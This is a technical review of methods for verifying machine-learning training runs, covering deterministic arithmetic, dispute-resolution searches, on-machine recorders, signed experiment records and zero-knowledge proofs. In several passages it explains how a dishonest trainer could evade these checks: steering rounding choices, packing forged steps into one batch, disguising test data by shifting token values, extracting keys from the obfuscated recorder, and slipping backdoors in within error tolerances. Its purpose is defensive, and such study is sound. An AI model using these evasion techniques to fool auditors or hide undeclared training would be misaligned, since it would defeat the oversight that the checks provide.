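*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how the order of additions affects a rounded sum, using 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic. Adding them in that order gives about 0.200000003, the closest 32-bit number to 0.2. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then −0.1 gives about 0.200000018, because the computer rounds the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 before adding −0.1.

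A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines the partial sums. GPU models differ in how many computing units they have and how quickly data reaches each unit, so they add the numbers in different orders. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes of differing results. Some software computes a × b + c in a single instruction that rounds once, while other software rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. When Srivastava and colleagues gave five types of GPU the same seed, lists of up to 40,960 random numbers were identical, but longer lists differed.

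### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues designed their method for a client that pays a trainer to build a model. The client accepts the model by default. If the client becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to repeat the run, and a judge settles any disagreement. This approach is called optimistic verification because most results go unchecked.

An obvious way to get identical weights is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and then round. Differences caused by the order of addition start in the last digits, so rounding usually removes them. It fails when a result lies almost exactly halfway between two rounded values. Another of their examples adds 10.02, 13.162813187 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and rounds the sum to 16 bits:

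| Order of addition | 32-bit sum | Rounded to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10.02 + 13.162813187 + 0.2 | 23.3828144 | 23.390625 |
| 10.02 + 0.2 + 13.162813187 | 23.3828125 | 23.375 |

The 16-bit format has no number between these two results, so rounding turns a difference of two millionths into one of more than a hundredth. Mismatches like this quickly make two training runs diverge.

The trainer therefore logs its rounding decisions. It computes each layer of the network in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits. For each number, it records either the direction it rounded or that the number was too far from the halfway point for another processor to round it differently. The auditor repeats the calculation and follows the log wherever its own rounding went the other way. This works as long as the two processors' 64-bit results never differ by more than a set margin.

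Srivastava and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-50 (23 million weights) from scratch and fine-tuned GPT-2 (117 million weights) on Shakespeare. The trainer and auditor ended with identical weights for every pairing of three types of NVIDIA GPU.

| Per training step | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Trainer's time | 28 s | 11 s |
| Auditor's time | 31 s | 13.5 s |
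| Compressed rounding log | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Roundings the auditor had to correct | about 25 | about 21 |

The main limitation is the size of the log. Training ResNet-50 for 100 passes over 50,000 pictures takes about 78,000 steps, so the full log would take up about 7.5 terabytes, while the model's weights take up less than 100 megabytes. The auditor needs almost none of the log. In these tests, coarser rounding left nothing to correct, but it slowed training.

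A dishonest trainer could also misuse the log. If it knows which GPU the auditor has, it can find the n roundings where the auditor will follow its choice, compute up to 2ⁿ slightly different models and release the one it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a small risk, because models trained on different GPUs ended up about 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models trained on the same data in different orders. But nobody was searching for a harmful combination of roundings in those runs, and the researchers leave the question open.

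### Finding the first disagreement

The trainer and the auditor each hash the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree over the hashes. If the two roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the parties search for the first step where their runs diverge, using a procedure that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed for blockchains.

Suppose a run has a million steps, both parties hashed the weights after each step, and the trainer secretly trained on test questions at step 600,000. A tree with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves can hold all the hashes. In each round, the parties compare the hash that covers the first half of the remaining range.

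| Round | Steps under the compared hash | Result | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | Same | 524,289 to 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 524,289 to 786,432 | Different | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 524,289 to 655,360 | Different | 524,289 to 655,360 |
| 4 | 524,289 to 589,824 | Same | 589,825 to 655,360 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | 599,999 | Same | 600,000 |

After twenty rounds, the parties agree on the weights after step 599,999 but disagree on those after step 600,000. Either party can give the judge the earlier weights, since both accept the hash of those weights. The judge runs one step on the batch the client specified and checks whose result matches. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

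### Verde's two-level search

Hashing a large model after every step takes time. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reports that hashing the weights and optimizer state took about 2.5 seconds for a model with one billion weights and 15 seconds for one with eight billion. Verde, developed mainly at the startup Gensyn, therefore starts with a few checkpoints and adds more only if there is a dispute.

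The client gives the same job to at least two trainers, and a referee, who may be the client, settles any disagreement. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. If two trainers return different weights, the search goes as follows:

1. Each trainer sends the hashes of N checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee finds the first one that differs.
2. The trainers rerun the segment that ends there, recording N checkpoints within it. They repeat this until the segment is a single step.
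3. For that step, each trainer sends a hash for every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs.
4. The referee finds the first operation that differs. If the trainers disagree about the operation or its inputs, the referee can decide from the model's specification and the earlier hashes. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operation.

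With N = 100, narrowing a million steps down to one takes three levels instead of twenty halvings. Each trainer reruns 1/N + 1/N² + … = 1/(N − 1) of the training, or about 1%, but has to store several terabytes of checkpoints for a model with eight billion weights. With N = 20, it reruns about 5% and stores a few hundred gigabytes. The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

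Instead of logging roundings, Verde fixes the order of arithmetic with a library called RepOps. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum:

Cᵢⱼ = Aᵢ₁B₁ⱼ + Aᵢ₂B₂ⱼ + … + AᵢₖBₖⱼ

A GPU can compute many entries at once, in any order, but RepOps always adds the terms within an entry from left to right. This leaves part of the GPU idle, especially with small matrices.

| Task | GPU | Extra time compared with standard software |
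|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT | A100 | 312% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama (1 billion weights) | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama (8 billion weights) | A100 | 126% |

Since at least two trainers each do the whole job, training the smaller Llama this way on A100s takes at least 3.3 times as much GPU time as ordinary training. All these tests used 32-bit numbers and a single GPU.

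Arun and colleagues object that logged rounding depends on differences between chips staying within the extra digits, which nobody guarantees. The criticism is fair, because Srivastava and colleagues chose their margins by testing random inputs on pairs of GPUs. If a rare calculation exceeded the margin, an honest auditor could get different weights and accuse an honest trainer. Verde instead relies on all the chips following the same standard for rounding a single operation. Arun and colleagues also criticize the size of the logs, but they understate the problem by attributing the figure of 18 MB per step to a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, when the tested version had 117 million.

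### Open-1B, a model trained for replay

Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, extended RepOps to clusters and in September 2026 released Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They trained it on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps, using 48 H100 GPUs. The order of the data depends on the random seed but not on the number of GPUs, and the cluster always adds the GPUs' gradients in the same order. A single computer can therefore do each GPU's work in turn and get exactly the same result, even on an ordinary processor or an Apple machine.

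They published the data, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. They invite many auditors to replay individual steps instead of waiting for a dispute. At the published speeds, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay a typical step, and a consumer device would take longer. An auditor checking a step between two checkpoints presumably also has to replay the steps since the previous checkpoint. If auditors picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 picks on average to cover the whole run.

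Donaghy and colleagues write that the run's final hash definitively proves that they trained the model as declared. This is an overstatement, because a hash only records a result and auditors still have to reproduce every step. RepOps is also proprietary, so anyone who audits Gensyn's model has to rely on Gensyn's own software.

The run was also slow. Without hashing, the cluster processed 217,500 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for standard software, or 5.2 times as many. Hashing added about six seconds per step, which made standard software 6.7 times as fast. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of this added time by hashing on the GPUs.

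### Accepting small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets each machine use its normal, fast arithmetic and accepts results that differ slightly. As in Verde, a dispute narrows to a single operation, but it is then decided by whether the difference is small enough to be rounding. TAO was tested on finished models answering queries, not on training.

One limit comes from the mathematics of rounding. For a sum of n numbers xᵢ,

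|ŝ − s| ≤ γ Σ|xᵢ|, where γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Here s is the exact sum, ŝ is the computed one, and u is the largest relative error from one rounding, about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 1,000 numbers of size 1, the limit is about 0.06.

This limit holds for any order of addition, but it is loose enough for attackers to exploit. By making changes within such limits throughout the model, Yao and colleagues switched the output of BERT-large, a language model, to a chosen wrong answer in up to 59% of attempts. A tighter statistical version of the limit stopped these attacks on BERT-large but still let up to 2.4% succeed on Qwen3-8B, a larger language model. When they used limits measured on real GPUs, no attack succeeded and 1,000 honest runs produced no false alarms. TAO therefore uses the mathematical limit to reject gross errors and leaves closer cases to a committee, which votes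 using the measured limits. TAO added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B.

*OVIG*, by some of the same researchers, applies the same approach to training. After the trainer has committed to its checkpoints, a committee reruns randomly chosen segments and compares gradients. This added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the attacks tested succeeded. However, when limits measured on one dataset were applied to another, 1.1% of honest segments were wrongly rejected.

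Since the committee checks only some segments, the trainer also pays a deposit, which it loses if it fails the check. Honest work pays better than cheating if

(p − f)(R + D) > S + (1 − p)V

where p is the chance of catching a cheat, f the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest trainer, R the fee, D the deposit, S the training cost saved by cheating, and V any other gain from cheating. Suppose the fee is $10,000, cheating saves $4,000, p is 20% and f is 0.5%. A deposit of just over $10,500 then deters a trainer who only wants to save money. If planting a backdoor is worth another $100,000 to the trainer, the deposit has to exceed $420,000. Such deposits are hard to set when nobody knows what a backdoor is worth to the trainer.

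### Who has to be honest

| Method | Who has to be honest | What they repeat | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | One auditor and the judge | The whole run | The trainer shares its data, weights and rounding log |
| Verde | One of the trainers and the referee | The whole run | All trainers use RepOps |
| Open-1B | At least one auditor for every step | The whole run, divided among auditors | The data is public, and RepOps works as described |
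| *OVIG* | Most of the committee | Random segments | Whoever measures the limits does so honestly, and the committee can see the data |

These methods need only one honest party, but with the first two, that party must be able to afford the whole run. If all of Verde's trainers return the same false result, no dispute arises, and if they return different false results, the referee still accepts one of them. Arun and colleagues warn that trainers might collude or suffer the same fault, for example because they use the same data centre.

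Except for Open-1B, these methods are for clients who outsource the work and specify the data and code themselves. A developer that makes claims about its own model chooses both, and an outsider can repeat the run only if the developer shares them and has recorded the run in the right way from the start. Even then, a replay doesn't reveal discarded runs. Replaying Open-1B, for example, can't show whether its developers tried other random seeds before settling on 42.

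### Use in decentralized networks

Decentralized training networks combine computers whose owners may not know or trust one another, so these networks need a way to check who did the work correctly. Gensyn is building such a network, but by late 2026 its public products used reproducible arithmetic mainly to run and evaluate finished models. In August 2025, Gensyn introduced Judge, which uses Verde to make evaluations of AI outputs reproducible. According to Binance's *Gensyn's Vision*, the main network launched on 22 April 2026 with Delphi, a platform for information markets, as its first application.

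The company's training products have not lasted as well. According to Gensyn's documentation, RL Swarm, a system for joint reinforcement learning over the internet, is archived and no official swarms are running. Its current tool, the Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), runs trained models with up to 72 billion weights. Each run produces a receipt that ties the model, prompt and settings to the output. Anyone can check that the receipt is internally consistent, or repeat the run to see whether the output matches. Ortega, Decker and Boneville warn in *Introducing REE* that a receipt can't show whether the prompt was truthful or a benchmark well designed.

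Software updates can also break old receipts. Version 0.6.0 of REE changed the last bits of one calculation's result, so some receipts from version 0.5.0 may no longer reproduce in the current version, 0.8.0. Gensyn tells users to check these receipts in a compatible older environment. Anyone who wants to replay a run years later therefore has to keep the old software as well as the record.

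## Certified research results: Training Witnesses and K-Veritas

Reviewers for machine learning conferences seldom have time to rerun the experiments in the papers they judge. In the summer of 2026, more than a thousand people tried to rerun such experiments with AI coding agents as part of Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants chose papers from that year's ICML, one of the field's main conferences. Their agents tested each paper's claims one by one, and a language model graded the published logbooks.

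Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. The automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and rated 266 papers, or 12%, as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim turned out to be false or disputed. The confirmed errors include a flawed theorem and code whose loss function differed from the one in the paper's theory. But closer review showed that some of the agents' refutations were wrong.

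Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Another user examined one of these conflicts in a reply to ProCreations, the second-place participant. The disputed claim covered values of a setting α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations had tested α at exactly 2/3 and found the claim false. Another participant had tested four smaller values, found that the claim held, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each contained evidence for its own conclusion.

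Many other claims remained undecided because code or data was missing, or because the agents could run only small tests. Even a "full" reproduction could differ from the original experiment. For example, Hugging Face (2026) let agents replace a paid language model with a similar open one if the paid model wasn't the paper's own contribution.

Published code helps, but it often doesn't account for every number in a paper. *ReproBridge* (2026) covers 36 ICML papers whose official code was available and affordable to run, and 1,029 of their 1,463 main results (70%) could be matched numerically. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI system audit 100 papers from that conference. Of these, 87 came with code, but the system found the code behind every result it traced in only 8.

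A failed rerun may be due to a problem with the paper or with the agent. Even a successful rerun doesn't show what happened in the authors' own run, so two systems from 2026 collect evidence during the original experiment.

### How Training Witnesses records a step

Liu and Sharma want the trainer, not the verifier, to bear most of the cost of verification. In their system, Training Witnesses, a recording program runs on the trainer's own machine alongside the training software. At each step:

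1. The recorder fingerprints the current weights and optimizer state and hashes the batch.
2. The training software updates the weights, and the recorder fingerprints the result.
3. The recorder computes a random-looking number between 0 and 1 from these entries, the previous record and a nonce issued for the run. If the number is 0.01 or less, it checks the step.
4. To check a step, it restores the earlier weights and optimizer state, runs the declared update program on the recorded batch, and compares the outcome with the entry.
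5. It adds the hash of the previous record and signs the new one. Each signing key is used for one record only.

As in *SciCheck*, the trainer commits to its entries before the random draw. The calculation also uses a secret that the trainer doesn't know. Otherwise, the trainer could try many versions of a batch and pick one that avoids a check.

The fingerprints at the end of one step must match those at the start of the next, which makes it hard to insert an extra update between two recorded ones. The recorder also measures the size of the declared update program, because a large enough program could contain a hidden dataset and train the model on it without the data appearing in a batch.

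The replay runs on the same machine moments after the original step, so the trainer doesn't need to save a checkpoint for every step or make its arithmetic reproducible on other processors. The verifier checks the signatures, links, random draws and reported replay results in the record without repeating any training. Verification therefore takes little compute, but the verifier has to trust the recorder's reports that replays matched.

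### Fingerprinting the weights

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, as Verde's developers found. Liu and Sharma instead multiply each weight matrix θ by a narrow, fixed matrix Q and hash the much smaller product θQ.

Suppose one row of a weight matrix is (3, 1, 4, 2) and Q is a single column of four entries, each 0.5. The product is 5, half the sum of the row. Changing only one weight changes the product, so a cheat who wants to keep it at 5 has to change at least two, for example by changing the row to (4, 0, 4, 2).

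In general, if Q is random and has l columns, changing a row without changing its product with Q requires altering at least l + 1 of the row's weights. A cheat that alters fewer therefore changes the fingerprint. When the recorder checks a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight directly, and the more weights have been altered, the more likely this comparison is to find a difference.

The verifier can check that the released weights came from the recorded run by applying the same matrix to them and looking for the result in the record. For each checkpoint the trainer wants to release, the recorder also stores an ordinary hash of the whole file and a few sampled weights.

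### Searching the record for a passage

Unlike a short Merkle proof, a Training Witnesses record can show that a passage is absent as well as present, because it contains a hash of every passage of L tokens in every batch. For a passage of tokens x₁ to x_L, the hash is

x₁aᴸ⁻¹ + x₂aᴸ⁻² + … + x_L mod p

where a is a fixed number and p a large prime. With L = 3 and a = 10, the tokens 2, 7, 4 give 274. Moving one token along, to 7, 4, 9, gives 749. The recorder can get this from the previous hash by removing the 2, multiplying by ten and adding the 9, so hashing overlapping passages takes little work. A separate cryptographic hash covers the whole batch.

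For an inclusion query, the verifier hashes a passage and finds the hash in the record. For an exclusion query, the verifier searches the entire record and finds no match. To check that a model never saw a test set, the verifier can search for every question in the set. This search misses reworded questions and questions shorter than L tokens.

Liu and Sharma say their method can also rule out training on test data when only the finished model is public and the training data and code stay secret. A trainer could get around this by adding 1 to every token number in the test questions and having the update program subtract 1 again before training. The record would then contain hashes of meaningless text, so a search would find no test questions, but every replay would still match. The limit on the program's size wouldn't prevent this, because the subtraction takes one line of code. A verifier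 who can read the update program would notice the subtraction.

The starting weights are another gap. The verifier receives them, but the proof assumes that the trainer hasn't hidden much undeclared information in them. For training from scratch, the verifier could require publicly generated random weights, much as Choi and colleagues proposed.

### What checking one step in a hundred can catch

Suppose the recorder checks each step with probability p, and a check always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

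1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of catching the trainer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

A trainer with 300 false steps has the same 95% risk of being caught whether the run has a thousand steps or a million. Checking 10% of steps would raise the risk to 95% with only 29 false steps, but the trainer would have to replay ten times as many steps.

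A trainer is less likely to be caught if it concentrates the cheating in a few steps. If it spreads 500 test questions over 300 batches, it will probably be caught. If all 500 fit into one batch, the trainer will escape detection 99% of the time, and it could repeat that batch ten times and still escape 90% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the changes evenly over the run in their tests of undeclared data, which makes the changes easier to catch.

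A trainer could also keep restarting until no false step is checked. This takes 1/(1 − p)ᵏ complete runs on average, where k is the number of false steps. With p = 0.01, that is just under three runs for 100 false steps and about 20 for 300, whereas Liu and Sharma estimate 100 runs. The protection against this is a rule in their proof that each nonce is good for one attempt and an abandoned run counts as a failure. The rule helps only if the verifier tracks how often a trainer asks for a new nonce.

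The paper's full bound has further terms because a check can miss a false step. Suppose the trainer makes a change that leaves the fingerprint the same. Apart from the negligible chance that someone breaks the cryptography, the proof guarantees only that the recorder catches such a step with probability

p · G / N

where N is the number of weights in the model and G is the smallest number of weights that such a change must affect. If Q has 100 columns and the change is confined to one row, G is 101. For a model with two billion weights, the guaranteed chance is then about one in two billion per false step, and 300 such steps would hardly improve it.

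An ordinary gradient step on undeclared data changes nearly every weight, so a check would almost always expose it, and the simple formula is about right. The weak guarantee matters when a trainer designs a small change to avoid the fingerprint. It would take experiments to find out whether such a change could do anything useful.

### Tests on models of up to two billion weights

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2.02 billion weights, checking 1% of steps. They split the largest model between two GPUs. In this setting, recording increased training time by at most 19% and GPU memory use by at most 11%. GPUs that share a model spend part of their time exchanging data, and the recorder can do much of its copying during these pauses. The slowdown was far greater for Open-1B, whose training had to be reproducible on any machine.

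Liu and Sharma replaced, added and removed training data for a model with 100 million weights without declaring the changes. Their system detected these changes with near certainty at the amounts earlier research had found sufficient to plant harmful behaviour in a model. The memory test by Choi and colleagues was also fairly fast but didn't reliably detect added data. A method by Madrigal-Cianci and Chordia, which copies the full training state to replay steps later, was much slower.

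The matrix Q is visible in the record, so a trainer can look for changes that avoid it. Liu and Sharma tried this on a finished model, using an optimizer to change its output on chosen texts while trying to keep its ordinary output and its fingerprint the same. They restricted the changes to directions that shouldn't affect the fingerprint. The fingerprint still exposed every attempt they report, presumably because computers round numbers. Trying to keep the fingerprint unchanged also limited how far they could alter the model's behaviour. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one type of attack on a small model, and the mathematical proof doesn't cover rounding.

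The experiments used at most two GPUs at a time. Liu and Sharma find that the overhead grows fairly predictably with model size, but they haven't shown whether this holds on the large clusters that companies use for their main models.

### The obfuscated program on the trainer's machine

All of these guarantees depend on the recorder working correctly, even though it runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma's proof assumes that the part of the recorder that signs entries comes with cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. A zero-knowledge virtual machine could supply this evidence, but they didn't use one in the system they tested, because it would have been slower.

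They instead distribute the signing part as an obfuscated program, scrambled so that whoever has it can't easily work out how it works or extract its keys. They call it an "engineering assumption" that the trainer can't imitate the program, copy its code or change it without invalidating the record. The security proof therefore applies to a different version of the system from the one with the measured overhead of 1.19.

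If the assumption fails, a trainer who extracted the keys could invent a run, report that every check succeeded and sign the whole record. Sampling 10% of steps instead of 1% wouldn't prevent this. VerifiableFL's exclaves keep the signing key from the trainer, but the verifier then has to trust the chip maker.

The recorder also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, which could try to replace functions the recorder relies on. Liu and Sharma guard against this by hashing the functions and rejecting suspicious operations, but they describe this protection as best-effort.

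To test the system, Liu and Sharma gave the package to an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a false record that a verifier would accept. It hadn't succeeded after eight hours, but a person with money at stake might spend months trying. They acknowledge that they didn't do a full professional security audit, and they don't claim that the obfuscation is completely secure. For now, a certificate from Training Witnesses is good evidence that a record is free of careless mistakes and casual cheating, but much weaker evidence that a well-funded developer hasn't faked it.

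### A leaderboard of certified runs

Liu and Sharma have also launched a public leaderboard where researchers can submit training runs. A researcher adds a few lines to the training code, and the recorder sends each entry to the website as it is made, so the researcher can't rewrite the record at the end of the run.

The website checks the record and compares its passage hashes with those of known text collections. Visitors can see which collections matched and what percentage of the text they account for. This could make comparisons between training methods fairer. If one model beats another by two points, readers can check whether the better model simply trained on more or different data.

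Researchers can record a model's test questions and answers in the same way, but the website doesn't verify the scoring. A researcher could therefore submit a truthful training record with an inflated score. The leaderboard also lists uncertified runs, for which readers still have to trust the trainer.

### What a K-Veritas record contains

K-Veritas aims to connect a number in a paper to the run that produced it, whatever kind of program the authors used. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that conferences ask authors to fill in checklists and sometimes have volunteers test the code. Neither practice shows that the code produced the published numbers. To illustrate the problem, they present two tables of plausible results, both invented, and ask readers to pick the real one.

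They call the missing property experiment nonrepudiation. It means that a tamper-evident record ties the reported numbers to a particular computation, and the author cannot later change or disown that record.

A researcher runs K-Veritas by typing a short command in front of the one that normally starts the experiment. K-Veritas saves everything the program prints, picks out the results, hashes the source files before and after the run, and monitors the hardware. At the end, it combines the session into a SHA-256 hash and sends only this hash to a signing service. The researcher receives a signed report, which anyone can check in a browser.

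One public record comes from a researcher who trained a language model with 15 million weights on short children's stories. It includes:

| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Result | Validation loss of 1.1907 at step 14,000 |
| Duration | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| Code | Hashes of 66 files, none of which changed during the run |
| Data | Hashes of 50 data files that the researcher didn't publish with the report |
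| Random seed | 1337, printed at the start |
| Hardware activity | Up to 99% GPU use and 8.46 GB of memory |
| Attempts | One run, which the researcher kept |

The last row addresses selective reporting, which training logs don't prevent. K-Veritas registers every run with the signing service when the run ends, even if it failed or was interrupted. If a researcher runs an experiment ten times and reports only the best result, the record therefore shows that there were ten runs. But K-Veritas registers only the runs made under it, so a researcher could try several seeds without it and then use it only for the one that worked.

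K-Veritas also checks whether the hardware readings rise and fall together, as they would if they came from one computation. If a paper reports training a large model but the GPU was idle, a reviewer has reason to be suspicious. A fake program could keep the GPU busy with other work, though Keita and Homan argue that this takes much of the effort that doing the research would take.

### Who can make a false record

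The signing key for K-Veritas stays with the service, so researchers can't extract it from their own machines as they might with Training Witnesses. The service never receives the data or results, which protects confidential work but also prevents it from checking whether a hash comes from a genuine session. A researcher could alter the observing program to describe a run that never took place, then ask the service to sign the hash.

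Keita and Homan acknowledge that a manipulated operating system or false hardware information could defeat K-Veritas, but they don't list an altered copy of the observer among the attacks. They conclude that someone cheating would have to run real computation or compromise the core of the operating system, which is true only if the service can recognize altered copies. They formally guarantee only that nobody can change the observer's record without breaking the signature scheme or the hash function.

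Keita and Homan plan to add hardware attestation and to share the signing among several independent services. They want conferences to make such records optional at first, then expected, then compulsory, which they estimate would take three to eight years. By October 2026, the public registry held 43 records from fields such as robotics, databases and machine learning. These show that the software works on different kinds of experiment, but not how well it would perform with thousands of submissions or resist determined cheats.

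K-Veritas can also log the actions of AI agents, which now run many experiments. It writes each selected action, such as a change to a file, into a hash chain before the action takes effect. The ICML project asked for detailed agent traces only from participants competing for two special prizes, so many of its logbooks may lack this kind of evidence.

### Genuine numbers from a poor experiment

One of the 43 records contains an evaluation that took 1.8 seconds. According to the report, there were too few hardware readings to judge whether real computation took place. The signature still ties the results to the code that printed them, but a script whose only line prints "accuracy 96%" could get an equally valid signature. Someone still has to read the code, where such a trick would be obvious.

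Errors in the design of an experiment are harder to spot. Keita and Homan cite a survey in which Kapoor and Narayanan found data leakage, such as test data getting into the training data, in 294 papers from 17 scientific fields. The numbers in such papers can be genuine. Suppose a model learns to diagnose a disease from 1,000 scans and scores 95% on 200 test scans, 50 of which were also in the training data. K-Veritas would correctly record the 95%, the code and the hashes of the data files, but it wouldn't detect the overlap because, by design, it doesn't examine the data.

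The record would be useful if another researcher later suspected a problem and obtained the data. The hashes would show whether the files were the originals, and the saved code would show how the authors had divided them. The authors could no longer claim that the published score came from a different version of the experiment.

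## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

K-Veritas keeps a researcher's data secret but can't check what the experiment did with it. A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a stated computation on its data and weights was correct without revealing them. The evidence is mathematical, so the verifier doesn't have to trust a chip maker or a recording program on the trainer's machine. The main drawback is that proving a training step takes more than a hundred times as long as running it.

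### From a computation to equations

The trainer first rewrites the computation as equations. Suppose a program computes y = (a + b) · c from secret numbers a, b and c. With an intermediate value s, this becomes:

s = a + b,  y = s · c

For a training step, the trainer writes similar equations for every intermediate output and gradient in the network, which can mean billions of values. The trainer commits to these values and then proves, without revealing them, that they satisfy the equations. The equations use whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so 0 follows p − 1.

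Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list four properties that such a proof needs:

- completeness: an honest trainer can always convince the verifier of a true statement;
- soundness: a trainer with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted;
- zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true;
- succinctness: the size of the proof and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

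The label "ZK" doesn't guarantee all four. Allen and colleagues point out that people in the cryptocurrency industry often use it for proofs that are merely succinct. Such a proof could reveal something about the training data.

### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Suppose a trainer has secret matrices A and B and claims that C is their product. With p = 101, the numbers are small enough to check by hand:

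```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

1. The trainer commits to all three matrices.
2. The verifier picks two random numbers, say u = 3 and v = 5.
3. The trainer mixes the rows of A in the proportions 1 − u and u, which gives −2 · (1, 2) + 3 · (3, 4) = (7, 8). It mixes the columns of B in the proportions 1 − v and v, which gives (10, 12).
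4. Mixing C in both ways gives a single number, 166, or 65 modulo 101.
5. If C is the product, the mixed row times the mixed column must give the same number. It does, since 7 · 10 + 8 · 12 = 166.

If the trainer had changed the 50 in C to 51, step 4 would give 181, which is 80 modulo 101, and the two sides would differ. This false entry goes unnoticed only if u or v is 0, which has about a 2% chance. Real systems use primes of around 255 bits, so the chance is negligible.

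The verifier can't carry out step 5 itself, because A and B are secret. In a large model, the mixed row may also contain thousands of numbers. A method from 1992 called the sumcheck protocol reduces the whole sum to one number from each matrix. The trainer treats the row (7, 8) as the values of the line 7 + X at X = 0 and X = 1, and the column (10, 12) as values of the line 10 + 2X. It sends their product:

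g(X) = (7 + X)(10 + 2X) = 70 + 24X + 2X²

The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. It then picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198. The trainer uses its commitments to A and B to prove that the two lines equal 11 and 18 at X = 4, and 11 · 18 = 198. A trainer with a false sum would have to send a false polynomial, which can agree with the true one at no more than two points. A sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve such rounds.

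The exchange described above reveals a few numbers, such as 11 and 18, which zero-knowledge versions hide with random masks. The verifier must make its choices after the trainer's commitments, because a trainer who knew u and v in advance could alter C without changing the mixture. If the trainer derives these choices from a hash of everything it has sent so far, it can produce the proof alone, and anyone can check it later.

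Functions such as the exponential don't reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the trainer proves that every pair of input and output appears in a public table. If the secret values are sᵢ and the table entry tⱼ occurs mⱼ times among them, then

Σ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ)

for a random β. If the secret values are 2, 2 and 5, for example, both sides equal 2/(β + 2) + 1/(β + 5). A secret value missing from the table would add a term on the left that nothing on the right could match.

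Writing such equations for every new program takes a lot of work. A zero-knowledge virtual machine avoids this by simulating a simple processor and proving that the processor followed each instruction of an ordinary program. The equations then have to describe the processor as well as the program's own arithmetic, which makes proving too slow even for the small signing part of Training Witnesses.

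### Process claims and outcome claims

Trainers can use these methods to prove two kinds of claim about a model:

- A process claim states that these weights came from this procedure on this committed data.
- An outcome claim states that these weights reach this score on this test.

A proof of a process claim normally has to cover every training step, including the gradient calculations, so the computation needed grows with the length of the run. An outcome claim requires only a proof that the finished model produced certain outputs. Neither claim implies the other, because an honest training run can produce a poor model, and a company that stole a good model could still prove the model's score.

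### Proving the training process

Garg and colleagues built the first practical proofs of training in 2023, for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. According to the comparison by Liang and colleagues, committing to a model with about 1,000 weights took an hour, and generating the 350 MB proof took ten minutes.

Logistic regression also allows a shortcut, because a single set of weights usually fits the data best. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) bases its proof on how close the weights are to this optimum. The shortcut doesn't work for large neural networks, because many different sets of weights perform about equally well.

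*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, a system that can prove the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step takes 882 seconds to prove. Kaizen merges the proofs of successive steps, so the verifier receives one proof of 1.63 MB and can check it in 130 milliseconds.

#### VeriLoRA

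Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved to much larger models in *zkLoRA* by proving only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. In LoRA, the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small extra matrices alongside them. The researchers renamed their system VeriLoRA for its 2026 publication.

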